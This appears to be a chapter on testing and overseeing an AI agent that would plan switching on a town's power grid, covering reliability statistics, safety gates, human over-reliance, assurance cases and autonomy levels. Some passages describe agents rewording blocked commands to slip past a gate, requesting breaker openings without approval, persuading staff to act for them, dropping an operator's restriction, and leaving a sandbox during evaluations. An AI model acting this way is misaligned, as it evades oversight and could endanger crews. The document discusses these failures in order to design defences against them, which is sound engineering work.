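If the grid agent can tell the simulator from the control room, 29,956 simulations without a failure put an upper bound on its failure rate only in the simulator. One partial remedy is to run the agent on live data without letting it act, and compare its proposals with what the operators did. The agent then sees real requests and real faults, though it may still work out that its proposed commands have no effect.

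### When evidence expires

The calculation assumes that every trial tested the same system. Pan and colleagues say engineers should document any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. If the town's supplier replaces the model after 2,500 trials without a failure, the calculation can't use those trials for the new agent.

The town's agent makes about 1,000 proposals a year. If the supplier updates the model every three months, each version handles about 250 proposals, and even a perfect record would only show that its failure rate is below about 1.2%. A hundred similar utilities that pooled their records could collect 25,000 proposals per version, which would lower that limit to about 0.012% if there were no failures. They would all have to run the same version with the same tools, so one bad update would reach all of them at once.

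A change with limited effects, such as a new layout for shift reports, should not require repeating the breaker tests. With ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects, but retraining a language model can alter its behaviour on any task. The safest arrangement is a contract that lets the town keep one version for a fixed period and test the next one before switching.

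Testing also has to start over after a repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the system may become. Testing alone can build confidence in the repaired system only by running it for a long time.

An agent that keeps a memory or learns from experience can change between trials. Engineers could reset its memory before each trial, but they would then be testing it without the memories it will have in use. When a self-improving system keeps an update, Pan and colleagues recommend treating that update as a repair, with its own version number, new tests and a comparison of failures before and after.

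### Ways to need fewer trials

Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate testing: running more tasks per day, feeding in more errors or hostile inputs, and making the surroundings harsher, for example with faulty tools. Running more tasks helps most when a system acts rarely in real life but engineers can test it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would take about 1.1 million years to show its expected failure. At the same reliability per hour, a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days.

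The grid agent is closer to the second case. If it takes 40 seconds to produce a plan, one copy can produce 29,956 plans in 14 days. The slow part is inventing 29,956 different, realistic repairs and working out which plans were right.

Engineers can also test rare conditions more often than they occur, then weight the results by how common those conditions are. Suppose 1% of repairs happen during storms. A random sample would need about 29,900 repairs to include 299 storm repairs. If the engineers instead test 299 storm repairs and see no failures, they can put the failure rate in storms below 1%, so storm failures add less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. Ordinary repairs need a separate test.

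This correction relies on knowing how common storms are, and it doesn't work for deliberately extreme tests. Engineers who heat a cable to age it faster can use physics to convert the result to normal temperatures. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no such smooth relationship between stress and failure, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive stress. Even if the agent copes with five broken tools at once, it may still fail when one meter freezes.

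Engineers can run large numbers of trials in a simulator, but those trials cannot reveal failures whose causes the simulator leaves out. If one real repair in 1,000 involves a fault that the simulator lacks, and the agent always mishandles that fault, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, even if the agent completes a million simulated repairs without a failure. Field records can help identify which faults the simulator should include.

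**Counting more common events.** Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied to Kalra and Paddock that developers could count crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers, and a hundred cars could cover that in a year.

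The town could similarly count overloads instead of blackouts. The argument holds only if the new system's minor failures turn into severe ones no more often than before. An agent might avoid nearly all the small overloads that human operators cause but still make a rare mistake that no operator would make, such as reversing a whole switching plan.

**Prior evidence.** A proof, a simple design or a record with similar systems can give engineers reason for confidence before testing begins. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers how to reason cautiously from an expert's uncertain claim. Conservative Bayesian inference does this by using only what the expert is willing to state and assuming the worst about everything else.

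Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials. The town wants to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000.

1. The cautious assumption for the 90% is that the system fails exactly once in 10,000 trials.
2. The cautious assumption for the other 10% is that it fails once in 1,000, since a much worse system would soon give itself away.
3. After n clean trials, the odds that the system is the bad one are (0.1 × 0.999^n) / (0.9 × 0.9999^n).
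4. These odds fall to 1 in 19, which is a 5% probability, after about 830 trials.

That is far fewer than 2,995, and the conclusion is now about the system rather than the test. But if the expert is only 50% confident, the same calculation gives about 3,270 trials, so a weak prior belief doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

The starting confidence must come from evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has produced n systems, all successful, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row would therefore justify 90% confidence. Few suppliers have eight earlier agents that each reached a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, let alone evidence that the new one is similar enough to them.

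Kalra and Paddock call for new test methods and for regulation that can adapt as evidence comes in, rather than waiting for billions of miles of driving. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the IEC standard also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing, although it highly recommends such testing at SIL 4.

### Moving the claim to a simple gate

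Perhaps the agent does not need a very low failure rate if a simple gate checks its commands. Suppose a much improved agent makes an unsafe proposal once in 100, and a much improved gate lets through one unsafe command in 10,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe command reaches the breakers once in a million proposals:

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000

Testing the combination directly would take about 3 million failure-free trials, compared with 299 for the agent and 29,956 for the gate if each were tested separately.

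The calculation no longer holds when one fault can make both the agent and the gate fail. If half of the gate's failures happen while a meter is frozen, and the frozen reading always misleads the agent, unsafe commands get through about 50 times in a million instead of once. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the agent's failures and the gate's would raise the rate to about 11 in a million. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of vehicle sensors in which errors in one module triggered errors in others, and models that treated the modules as independent fitted the results poorly.

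Other common causes of failure can include a wrong rating or an outdated network model that the agent and the gate both use, or an attacker who searches for a command that fools both. An agent that rewords a blocked command 100 times also gives the gate 100 chances to fail, which could raise the chance of a gate failure from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 100.

Multiplying is always correct if the second number is the gate's failure rate on the unsafe proposals that this agent makes. That rate may be much higher than the rate on unsafe commands that engineers invent, because the situations that confuse the agent may also cause the gate to fail. But if one in 100 of the agent's proposals is unsafe, the engineers would need about 3 million proposals to observe 29,956 real unsafe ones, as many as the direct test needs.

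Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about backup software. In one of their examples, three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure at all. Engineers who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of about 3 failures in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

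A strong reliability claim is still better made about a gate than about the agent. A gate can be small enough for engineers to prove properties of its code, and it doesn't change when the supplier updates the agent's model, so evidence about it stays valid for longer. Giving the gate its own meters would remove one of the most likely causes of both failing together. If the gate's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 holds across all operating conditions and the agent gets only one attempt per proposal, the combined failure rate can be no higher than 1 in 10,000, however often the two fail together.

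This limit applies only to hazards that the gate's rules cover. For any other hazard, the pair is only as reliable as the agent alone, which has a failure rate of 1 in 100.

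## When people should rely on an agent

When the operator decides whether to approve the agent's proposals, the town depends on her to catch hazards that the gate's rules leave out. Her approval adds protection only if she can tell good proposals from bad ones. She also has to accept the good ones, or the town gains nothing from the agent.

### Calibrated trust

In 2004, the researchers John Lee and Katrina See argued that people's trust in automation should match what the automation can do, and called this match calibrated trust. Calibration here refers to the person's trust, not the agent's stated confidence. An operator who trusts an agent too much tends to misuse it by accepting proposals she should have questioned. One who trusts it too little tends to reject helpful proposals, which researchers call disuse.

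Trust also has to vary with the situation, since an agent may be reliable for planned repairs but not in a storm. In *Understanding Is Key*, a survey of rail signallers about software that sets routes for trains, respondents agreed that the software performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption. They still kept it on, which suggests that they rely on it in some situations and take over in others. But the software helps them least during disruption, when they are busiest.

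### Measuring reliance

Researchers can measure trust with questionnaires because it is an attitude, but reliance is behaviour, so they have to record what people do with good and bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

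Suppose the town's engineers show the operator 200 proposals in a simulator, 40 of them faulty.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposal | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Faulty proposal | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Two error rates describe her reliance:

over-reliance = faulty proposals accepted / all faulty proposals = 8/40 = 20%

under-reliance = sound proposals rejected / all sound proposals = 8/160 = 5%

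She accepts 80% of the proposals, which is also the share that are sound, but this match doesn't show that her reliance is well calibrated. An operator who accepted 80% of proposals at random would have the same acceptance rate and an over-reliance of 80%.

These rates do not show whether the advice changed her mind. To find that out, most of the experiments in the review had people decide alone first, then see the advice and revise their answer if they wished. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathology experts, who made 560 assessments with AI support. In 67 of these, the experts changed their judgement to agree with the AI, correcting a wrong judgement in 29 cases and abandoning a right one in 38.

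The paper reports 38 harmful switches in 560 assessments, a rate of about 7%. Those assessments include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among experts who were right and received wrong advice was probably higher. Time pressure barely changed the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

People can oversee an agent by approving each action before it happens, watching the agent and vetoing actions they dislike, or reviewing its work afterwards. If the operator is busy with a phone call, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that stops only when vetoed carries on. The right choice depends largely on how soon harm could occur.

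| Time before harm | Example in the town | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A short circuit on the main line | Set and test the automatic protection beforehand, and review its records afterwards |
| Seconds | The agent adjusts the generator every ten seconds | Set the gate's limits, and review a sample of adjustments afterwards |
| Minutes | The flow on the main line rises by 2 MW a minute | Watch and veto, with a fallback controller if nobody responds |
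| Hours | A planned repair | Approve the plan, and every command to energise a line |

Approving every generator adjustment would require an operator to read 360 requests an hour. A veto takes less attention but has a deadline. If the flow starts at 92 MW and rises by 2 MW a minute, it reaches 100 MW in four minutes. An operator who needs one minute to notice, two to understand the problem and half a minute to act has 30 seconds to spare.

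Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is suitable when the actions are harmless or easy to undo, such as solver runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by looking only at outputs and need to supervise agents while the agents are working.

Software developers are moving from approving an agent's actions towards supervising it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often.

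### How closely people check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors it can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the operator approves a plan in July that uses the winter rating. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem, such as a frozen meter, because the system did not flag it.

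Training or selection may reduce the bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants in an identification task sometimes received wrong advice from an AI system. On easy items, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 18.2% for the general public.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of whether people reject dangerous commands when an agent asks for permission. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check built on a language model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

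Adding the human reviewers to the automatic check would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The reviewers caught 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. As with pairs of AI reviewers, a command that got past one check was more likely to get past the other.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an operator whose crew could be hurt. But real users also approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

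Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven kinds of action. The sample was not representative and the developers described their own habits, but the survey gives little reason to assume that high stakes make people careful.

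Habit only partly explains why users repeatedly approve agents' requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that these approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not what it would do.

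People also miss errors when they do look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that those tests did not detect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

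A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### When a better agent has a less watchful reviewer

Suppose the town's agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them contain errors, and the operator catches 60% of the errors. Four get through. A new version makes only 2 errors. The operator now sees a bad proposal once in 500 instead of once in 100, pays less attention, and catches 20%. On average, 1.6 errors get through:

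10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4

2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6

The agent is five times better, but the system is only 2.5 times safer. A smaller improvement in the agent could even make the system less safe. If the new version made 5 errors and the operator caught 10% of them, 4.5 would get through, compared with 4 before. The town is certain to benefit only if the new agent makes fewer than 4 errors, because then fewer get through than before even if the operator catches none.

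These figures are invented, and the experiments above do not show how quickly attention falls as agents improve. The town can measure this itself. It should test the operator and the agent together after every upgrade, because the operator may catch a smaller share of the new agent's errors than of the old one's.

### Do explanations help?

An explanation can help an operator find a mistake, but it can also make a bad plan more convincing, especially if it does not reflect how the agent reached the plan. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the whole problem. For example, an operator would find it hard to check "This order limits the voltage change" at her desk, but she could check "The main line will carry 95 MW, because demand is 130 MW and the generator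 supplies 35" in a few seconds.

Experiments have given mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study of clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Raees and Papangelis list several common kinds of explanation that had no effect on appropriate reliance, including similar past examples and the factors behind a prediction. But 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, who may use explanations differently from trained operators.

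*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test for agents. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly when they saw the ordinary record of the agent's steps. This rose to 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked to the supporting evidence.

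That is a difference of two answers out of 48. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and the improvement came entirely from accepting two more right ones. With the new display, they found errors in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

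Other experiments are more encouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing people the reasoning behind a system's advice helped them accept right advice, reject wrong advice and make correct decisions faster. Showing the system's confidence had no net benefit, because when confidence was low, people rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, greater transparency cut the time for correct decisions by a quarter without changing how much people said they trusted the system.

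Engineers should therefore measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately when they test an explanation. Suppose an explanation leads an operator to accept 156 of 160 sound plans instead of 144, and 16 of 40 faulty plans instead of 8. Her correct decisions rise from 176 to 180, but she also accepts twice as many faulty plans.

### Evidence from control rooms

Few experiments have been done in engineering control rooms, where AI advice is new. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision aids that a grid operator has installed in a control room. GridOptions offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line, and the control-room operators choose one and carry it out themselves. Having several plans lets them compare options, whereas a single proposal would encourage them to simply accept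 it.

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) ran a pilot with one participant in a realistic replica of a grid control room. He worked through seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus network, with and without advice from a neural network called ACAT. In five scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than his written procedures on every part of a questionnaire, and he avoided using it in many of them.

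He had good reasons. ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and it too often recommended disconnecting customers. He solved every scenario without disconnecting any. But he may also have undervalued ACAT. In one scenario, a score for how much he had to change the grid fell from 369 without ACAT to 182 with it, although he took about twice as long. Practice may explain part of the drop, since he scored 285 when he repeated the scenario without ACAT. The pilot had only one participant, so it cannot show how operators in general would behave, but it shows that disuse can be as real a problem as over-reliance.

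*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) studied AI advice in a simulated industrial control room. People who followed the advice more closely tended to be more aware of the situation, and those who trusted it more tended to react faster. These correlations do not show whether people followed the advice only when it was right.

### Making human checks more effective

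The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals and reserve them for more consequential decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that act freely inside a sandbox and ask permission only before acting outside it. The town could likewise have the operator approve the switching plan once, instead of command by command, and keep a separate approval for energising the line. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with larger decisions, though they may reject many plans out of preference rather than concern for safety.

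The request should also show what the action would do. "Main line rises from 67 to 95 MW; limit 100 MW" is more useful than the name of a breaker command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. The survey doesn't show whether inspecting changes made these developers more careful or whether they inspected changes because they were already careful.

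Engineers can measure how watchful a reviewer is by planting known errors. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If the town added 50 faulty proposals a year and the operator caught 30, her true catch rate would probably lie between about 46% and 72%. Software must prevent any planted command from reaching the breakers, and the operator should learn straight away whether she caught the error.

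It is less clear that planted errors make people more watchful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The experiment had no comparison group, so practice could explain the gain.

A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the agent. In the earlier frozen-meter example, the agent expected 98 MW on the main line, but the true figure would have been 105 MW. Suppose a separate meter in the town shows demand of 140 MW. An operator who subtracts the generator's 35 MW and writes down 105 MW before opening the agent's plan will notice the mismatch. Raees and Papangelis list such "cognitive forcing", which includes making people decide before they see the advice, among the methods with positive results. Cognitive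 forcing takes time, so it suits planned repairs better than emergencies.

Nobody can read everything an agent produces, so Aleti and colleagues propose "evidence-centric inspection". People would review selected evidence that the output should be relied on, such as how it meets each requirement, why the agent made its key decisions, and what the agent assumed or was unsure of. They report no experiment, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar display. It made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

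Part of the problem may be that the agent selects the evidence. The markers in that display followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent had wrongly classed as met still got a green tick. In the control room, the evidence should come from the meters, the solver and the gate, and the same items should appear for every plan so that the agent cannot leave out evidence against a plan.

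## From evidence to permission to operate

Someone has to decide what the town's agent may do, and be able to defend that decision after an accident. Solver checks, gate tests, failure counts and the operator's catch rate each provide only part of the evidence for that decision. In nuclear power, offshore oil and several other industries, companies combine such results in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made these cases compulsory for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people.

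### A case for the agent as adviser

An assurance case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "The agent cannot operate a breaker". Evidence is a test result, proof or record that bears on the claim, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it. Testers' failure to reach the switchgear from the agent's computer supports the claim only if they tried every route and nobody has added one since.

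Pan and colleagues propose a shorter version, called a reliability case, with headings for the system's intended function, operating envelope, definition of failure, metrics, tests, monitoring and limits. They filled one in for the self-driving car records described earlier, and recommend that engineers write one before giving any AI system more autonomy.

The main claim for the town could be that switching is at least as safe with the agent's advice as without it, for planned repairs within the agent's operating envelope. The comparison matters because operators also make mistakes when they plan alone. An adviser can cause harm only through the operator, so the argument has to show that the agent can only advise, that software flags plans that break a limit, and that the operator notices enough of the remaining faults. The results below are invented.

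| Claim | Evidence for the agent as adviser | If the agent may switch lines unattended |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent cannot operate equipment | Testers found no network route to the switchgear | False by design |
| 2. The operator gets a warning about any plan above 100 MW | A separate solver recomputes every plan | The gate can block such plans instead, but it covers only the hazards in its rules |
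| 3. The operator notices faults that the solver cannot | She caught 30 of 50 planted errors | Fails, because nobody reads the plan |
| 4. Outside its envelope, the agent stops advising | Separate software withheld its proposals in every test with a stale meter | Not enough, because someone or something must make a half-finished job safe |
| 5. The town can manage without the agent | Operators plan one repair a month by hand | Fails if nobody is there to take over |
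| 6. Investigators can reconstruct events | They explained 17 of 20 staged incidents | Still holds, but helps only afterwards |

Even the adviser's case is incomplete. The engineers would also need to compare operators who plan the same simulated repairs with and without the agent's advice, because catching 30 of 50 errors doesn't show that the operator does better with the agent.

The agent gave no dangerous orders in 1,000 simulated repairs, which puts its rate below about 1 in 330. If the operator catches 60% of such orders, fewer than about 1 in 825 repairs would involve one she misses. Losing claim 3 removes her check, so at 100 repairs a year the upper limit rises from one uncaught dangerous order in about eight years to one in just over three.

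Neither limit is good enough when the order could energise a line that people are working on. The crew's safety should therefore rest on something simpler. For example, each crew member can put a personal padlock on the line's switches, so that nobody can energise the line until every lock is off. Evidence about the locks stays valid whether the agent advises or acts alone.

### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

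In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its writers had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. They had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for some thirty years, and they had left open about 40% of the hazards they listed.

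The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages this. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, so she would prefer that they try to show it is unsafe. The town's engineers could easily make this mistake with claim 3 by writing that the operator "provides a substantial additional check", even though the same test shows that the operator missed 20 of 50 errors.

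Supporters of assurance cases have three main replies. One is independent challenge, in which a reviewer with no stake in the project tries to refute the argument. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but the review found that QinetiQ had not done the job properly. A reviewer therefore needs enough time and access to find problems, and the authority to delay approval.

Another reply is to record doubts in the case. In eliminative argumentation, a method developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list the ways each claim could be false and try to rule them out. For claim 1, a technician's laptop might connect the two networks, the supplier might have remote access, or the agent might persuade someone to enter a command for it. If the engineers rule out the first two, the third stays in the case as an open doubt. There may be other doubts that nobody has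 listed, so ruling out two of the three doesn't make the claim two-thirds certain.

The third remedy, expiry dates, most directly addresses the Nimrod team's reliance on past service. Claim 3 could expire after a year, or sooner if the model or the operator changes. The case would then not support using the agent until someone renewed the evidence.

These replies improve assurance cases but don't fully answer Leveson, because the same people may choose the reviewer, the doubts and the dates. There is also little experimental evidence on whether assurance cases prevent accidents. But somebody still has to decide when the search for ways a system could be unsafe has gone far enough, and a written case at least shows outsiders how that person decided. It makes sense to look for failures first and write the claims afterwards.

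### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard way to search for possible failures. For each part of a system, engineers ask how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have, how anyone would notice, and what would prevent or contain it. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI systems by sorting failures into four levels. The table applies these levels to the town.

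| Level | Failure | Possible cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The solver uses the winter rating in July | An outdated ratings file | The rating differs from the gate's | The gate keeps its own ratings |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent reruns a failing solver until the repair window closes | No limit on retries | A long run of identical calls | Stop after three attempts and tell the operator |
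| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent requests a breaker opening without approval | A deadline and excessive permissions | No approval matches the request | The gate requires a signed approval |
| 4. Network and governance | A lead agent drops the operator's restriction when it passes on the task | Handoffs in free text | The handoff differs from her request | Software checks each command against her own words |

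Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. A Level 2 failure means the agent's loop did not carry out its checks or stopping rules, while a Level 3 failure means its actions went beyond what people had authorised. One incident can involve all four levels, as Pan and colleagues find in the cybersecurity evaluations mentioned earlier: an open network path (Level 1), an agent that continued beyond its sandbox (Level 2), unauthorised effects on real systems (Level 3) and weak oversight of the test environment (Level 4). Retraining the model alone would leave the network path open and the oversight weak.

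Many FMEAs have ranked failures by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Suppose energising a line under repair scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, and a badly formatted shift report scores 2 × 8 × 4 = 64. The shift report then gets attention first, although it is far less severe. The composite scores for agents have the same flaw. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with priority tables in which severity comes first.

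A list of failing parts can also miss accidents in which no part seems to fail. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician accepts. The engineers therefore need to analyse what passes between the parts as well as the parts. They should also add to the table every failure that occurs in use, since one that was missing may reveal a gap in the assurance case.

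### Advise, recommend, act after approval, act alone

Al-Refai and colleagues argue that engineers should decide before deployment when an agent may advise, recommend or act. They call for graded autonomy, in which an agent gains authority over equipment in steps and loses that authority as soon as it leaves its validated operating envelope. The table below shows one way the town could do this.

| Level | What happens in the town | Evidence that could justify it | What should trigger a step down |
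|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The agent compares options, and the operator writes the plan | Operators make no more errors with it than without it | Its figures are wrong or arrive too late to use |
| Recommend | The agent proposes a full plan, and the operator carries it out | 299 varied repairs with no plan that breaks a hard constraint, and an acceptable rate of over-reliance | The operator catches fewer planted errors, or the supplier changes the model |
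| Act after approval | The gate releases the agent's commands once the operator approves them | Tests of the gate on this agent's own unsafe proposals, and a fallback for every stage | A command without valid approval, or a meter that disagrees with the others |
| Act alone | The gate releases commands that nobody has approved | Controls for every hazard the operator used to catch, long trials on live data, and a fallback that works without her | A severe miss, a failed test of the fallback, or conditions outside the envelope |

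The levels should apply to particular actions under particular conditions, not to the whole agent. The town's agent could run the solver on its own. It could also adjust the generator on its own by up to 2 MW while the main line carries less than 90 MW. It could open breakers after approval, but only recommend when to energise a line. A single level for all actions would either make the operator approve hundreds of harmless steps or leave dangerous ones unchecked.

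Letting the agent act alone is the hardest step to justify, partly because the evidence from the level below comes from an agent whose plans an operator had to approve. If nothing goes wrong on the grid for a year, that may be partly because the operator stopped several bad plans. To learn how the agent would perform alone, the engineers have to count all its faulty proposals, including those the operator corrected or stopped.

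Al-Refai and colleagues also suggest that in some applications an agent's autonomy could grow with positive feedback. This would be risky if the feedback came only from quiet weeks, which provide almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a storm. The town should set the thresholds for granting more autonomy beforehand, separately for each set of conditions. Pan and colleagues, who are more cautious, would limit early use to tasks that need human confirmation and keep irreversible actions behind a gate until the controls have proved reliable in the field.

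Withdrawing an agent's authority should be faster than restoring it. The gate can withdraw it automatically within a second, while people should take their time over restoring it. Minor problems may need only extra logging or a pause, but more serious ones call for blocking the action or isolating the agent.

Suddenly reducing the agent's authority can also be dangerous. If a meter freezes after the agent has opened the first of two breakers, revoking the agent's authority leaves the job half done and hands it to an operator who may not have been following it. A fallback controller should keep the grid stable while she catches up. She also needs regular practice, which is why claim 5 includes a monthly repair planned by hand.

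### How standards tie requirements to harm

Mature safety standards demand more evidence as the possible harm increases, but they measure that harm in different ways.

| Field and standard | What sets the level | Levels, from least to most demanding | What becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation software, DO-178C | The worst effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it | E, D, C, B, A | The number of objectives: none at E, 26 at D and 71 at A |
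| Cars, ISO 26262 | Severity, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily people can control it | Ordinary quality management, then A, B, C, D | Design and test methods, and limits on hardware failures |
| Industrial equipment, IEC 61508 | How much the safety function has to reduce the risk | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | Failure limits, design methods and independence of assessment |
| Nuclear plants, IEC 61226 | The function's importance in preventing or limiting an accident | C, B, A | Design rules, testing and separation from other systems |

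ISO 26262, the car standard, is the most useful of these for thinking about autonomy because it explicitly accounts for human control. A potentially fatal hazard that arises in moderately common situations gets level A if nearly every driver could easily avoid the harm, and level C if most drivers could not. The standard doesn't apply to power grids, but the reasoning does. An agent needs stronger evidence when nobody can correct it, even if its failure rate stays the same.

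In a common position, nuclear regulators from several countries advise extreme caution about claims that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In practice, plants back up important software with separate systems that work differently.

### The current rules for AI in safety functions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators by sorting AI systems into four levels, set out in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Level 0 systems process information with no link to decisions, and Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems can decide and act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. An agent that gives advice would roughly fit Level 1, and one that switches lines unattended would fit Level 3.

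EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they cover AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. It was due in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

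In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a separate concept paper that extends its technical guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules). The paper is guidance rather than law. The first systems to approach certification do much less than an agent. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expects them to warn pilots that a landing may overrun the runway and later to detect other aircraft.

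Other standards bodies are working on the same problem:

- **Aviation.** SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that contain AI. It was still a draft in 2025, and the first version concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service.
- **Cars.** ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It adds guidance on AI to the existing vehicle safety standards, but as a "publicly available specification" it ranks below a full standard.
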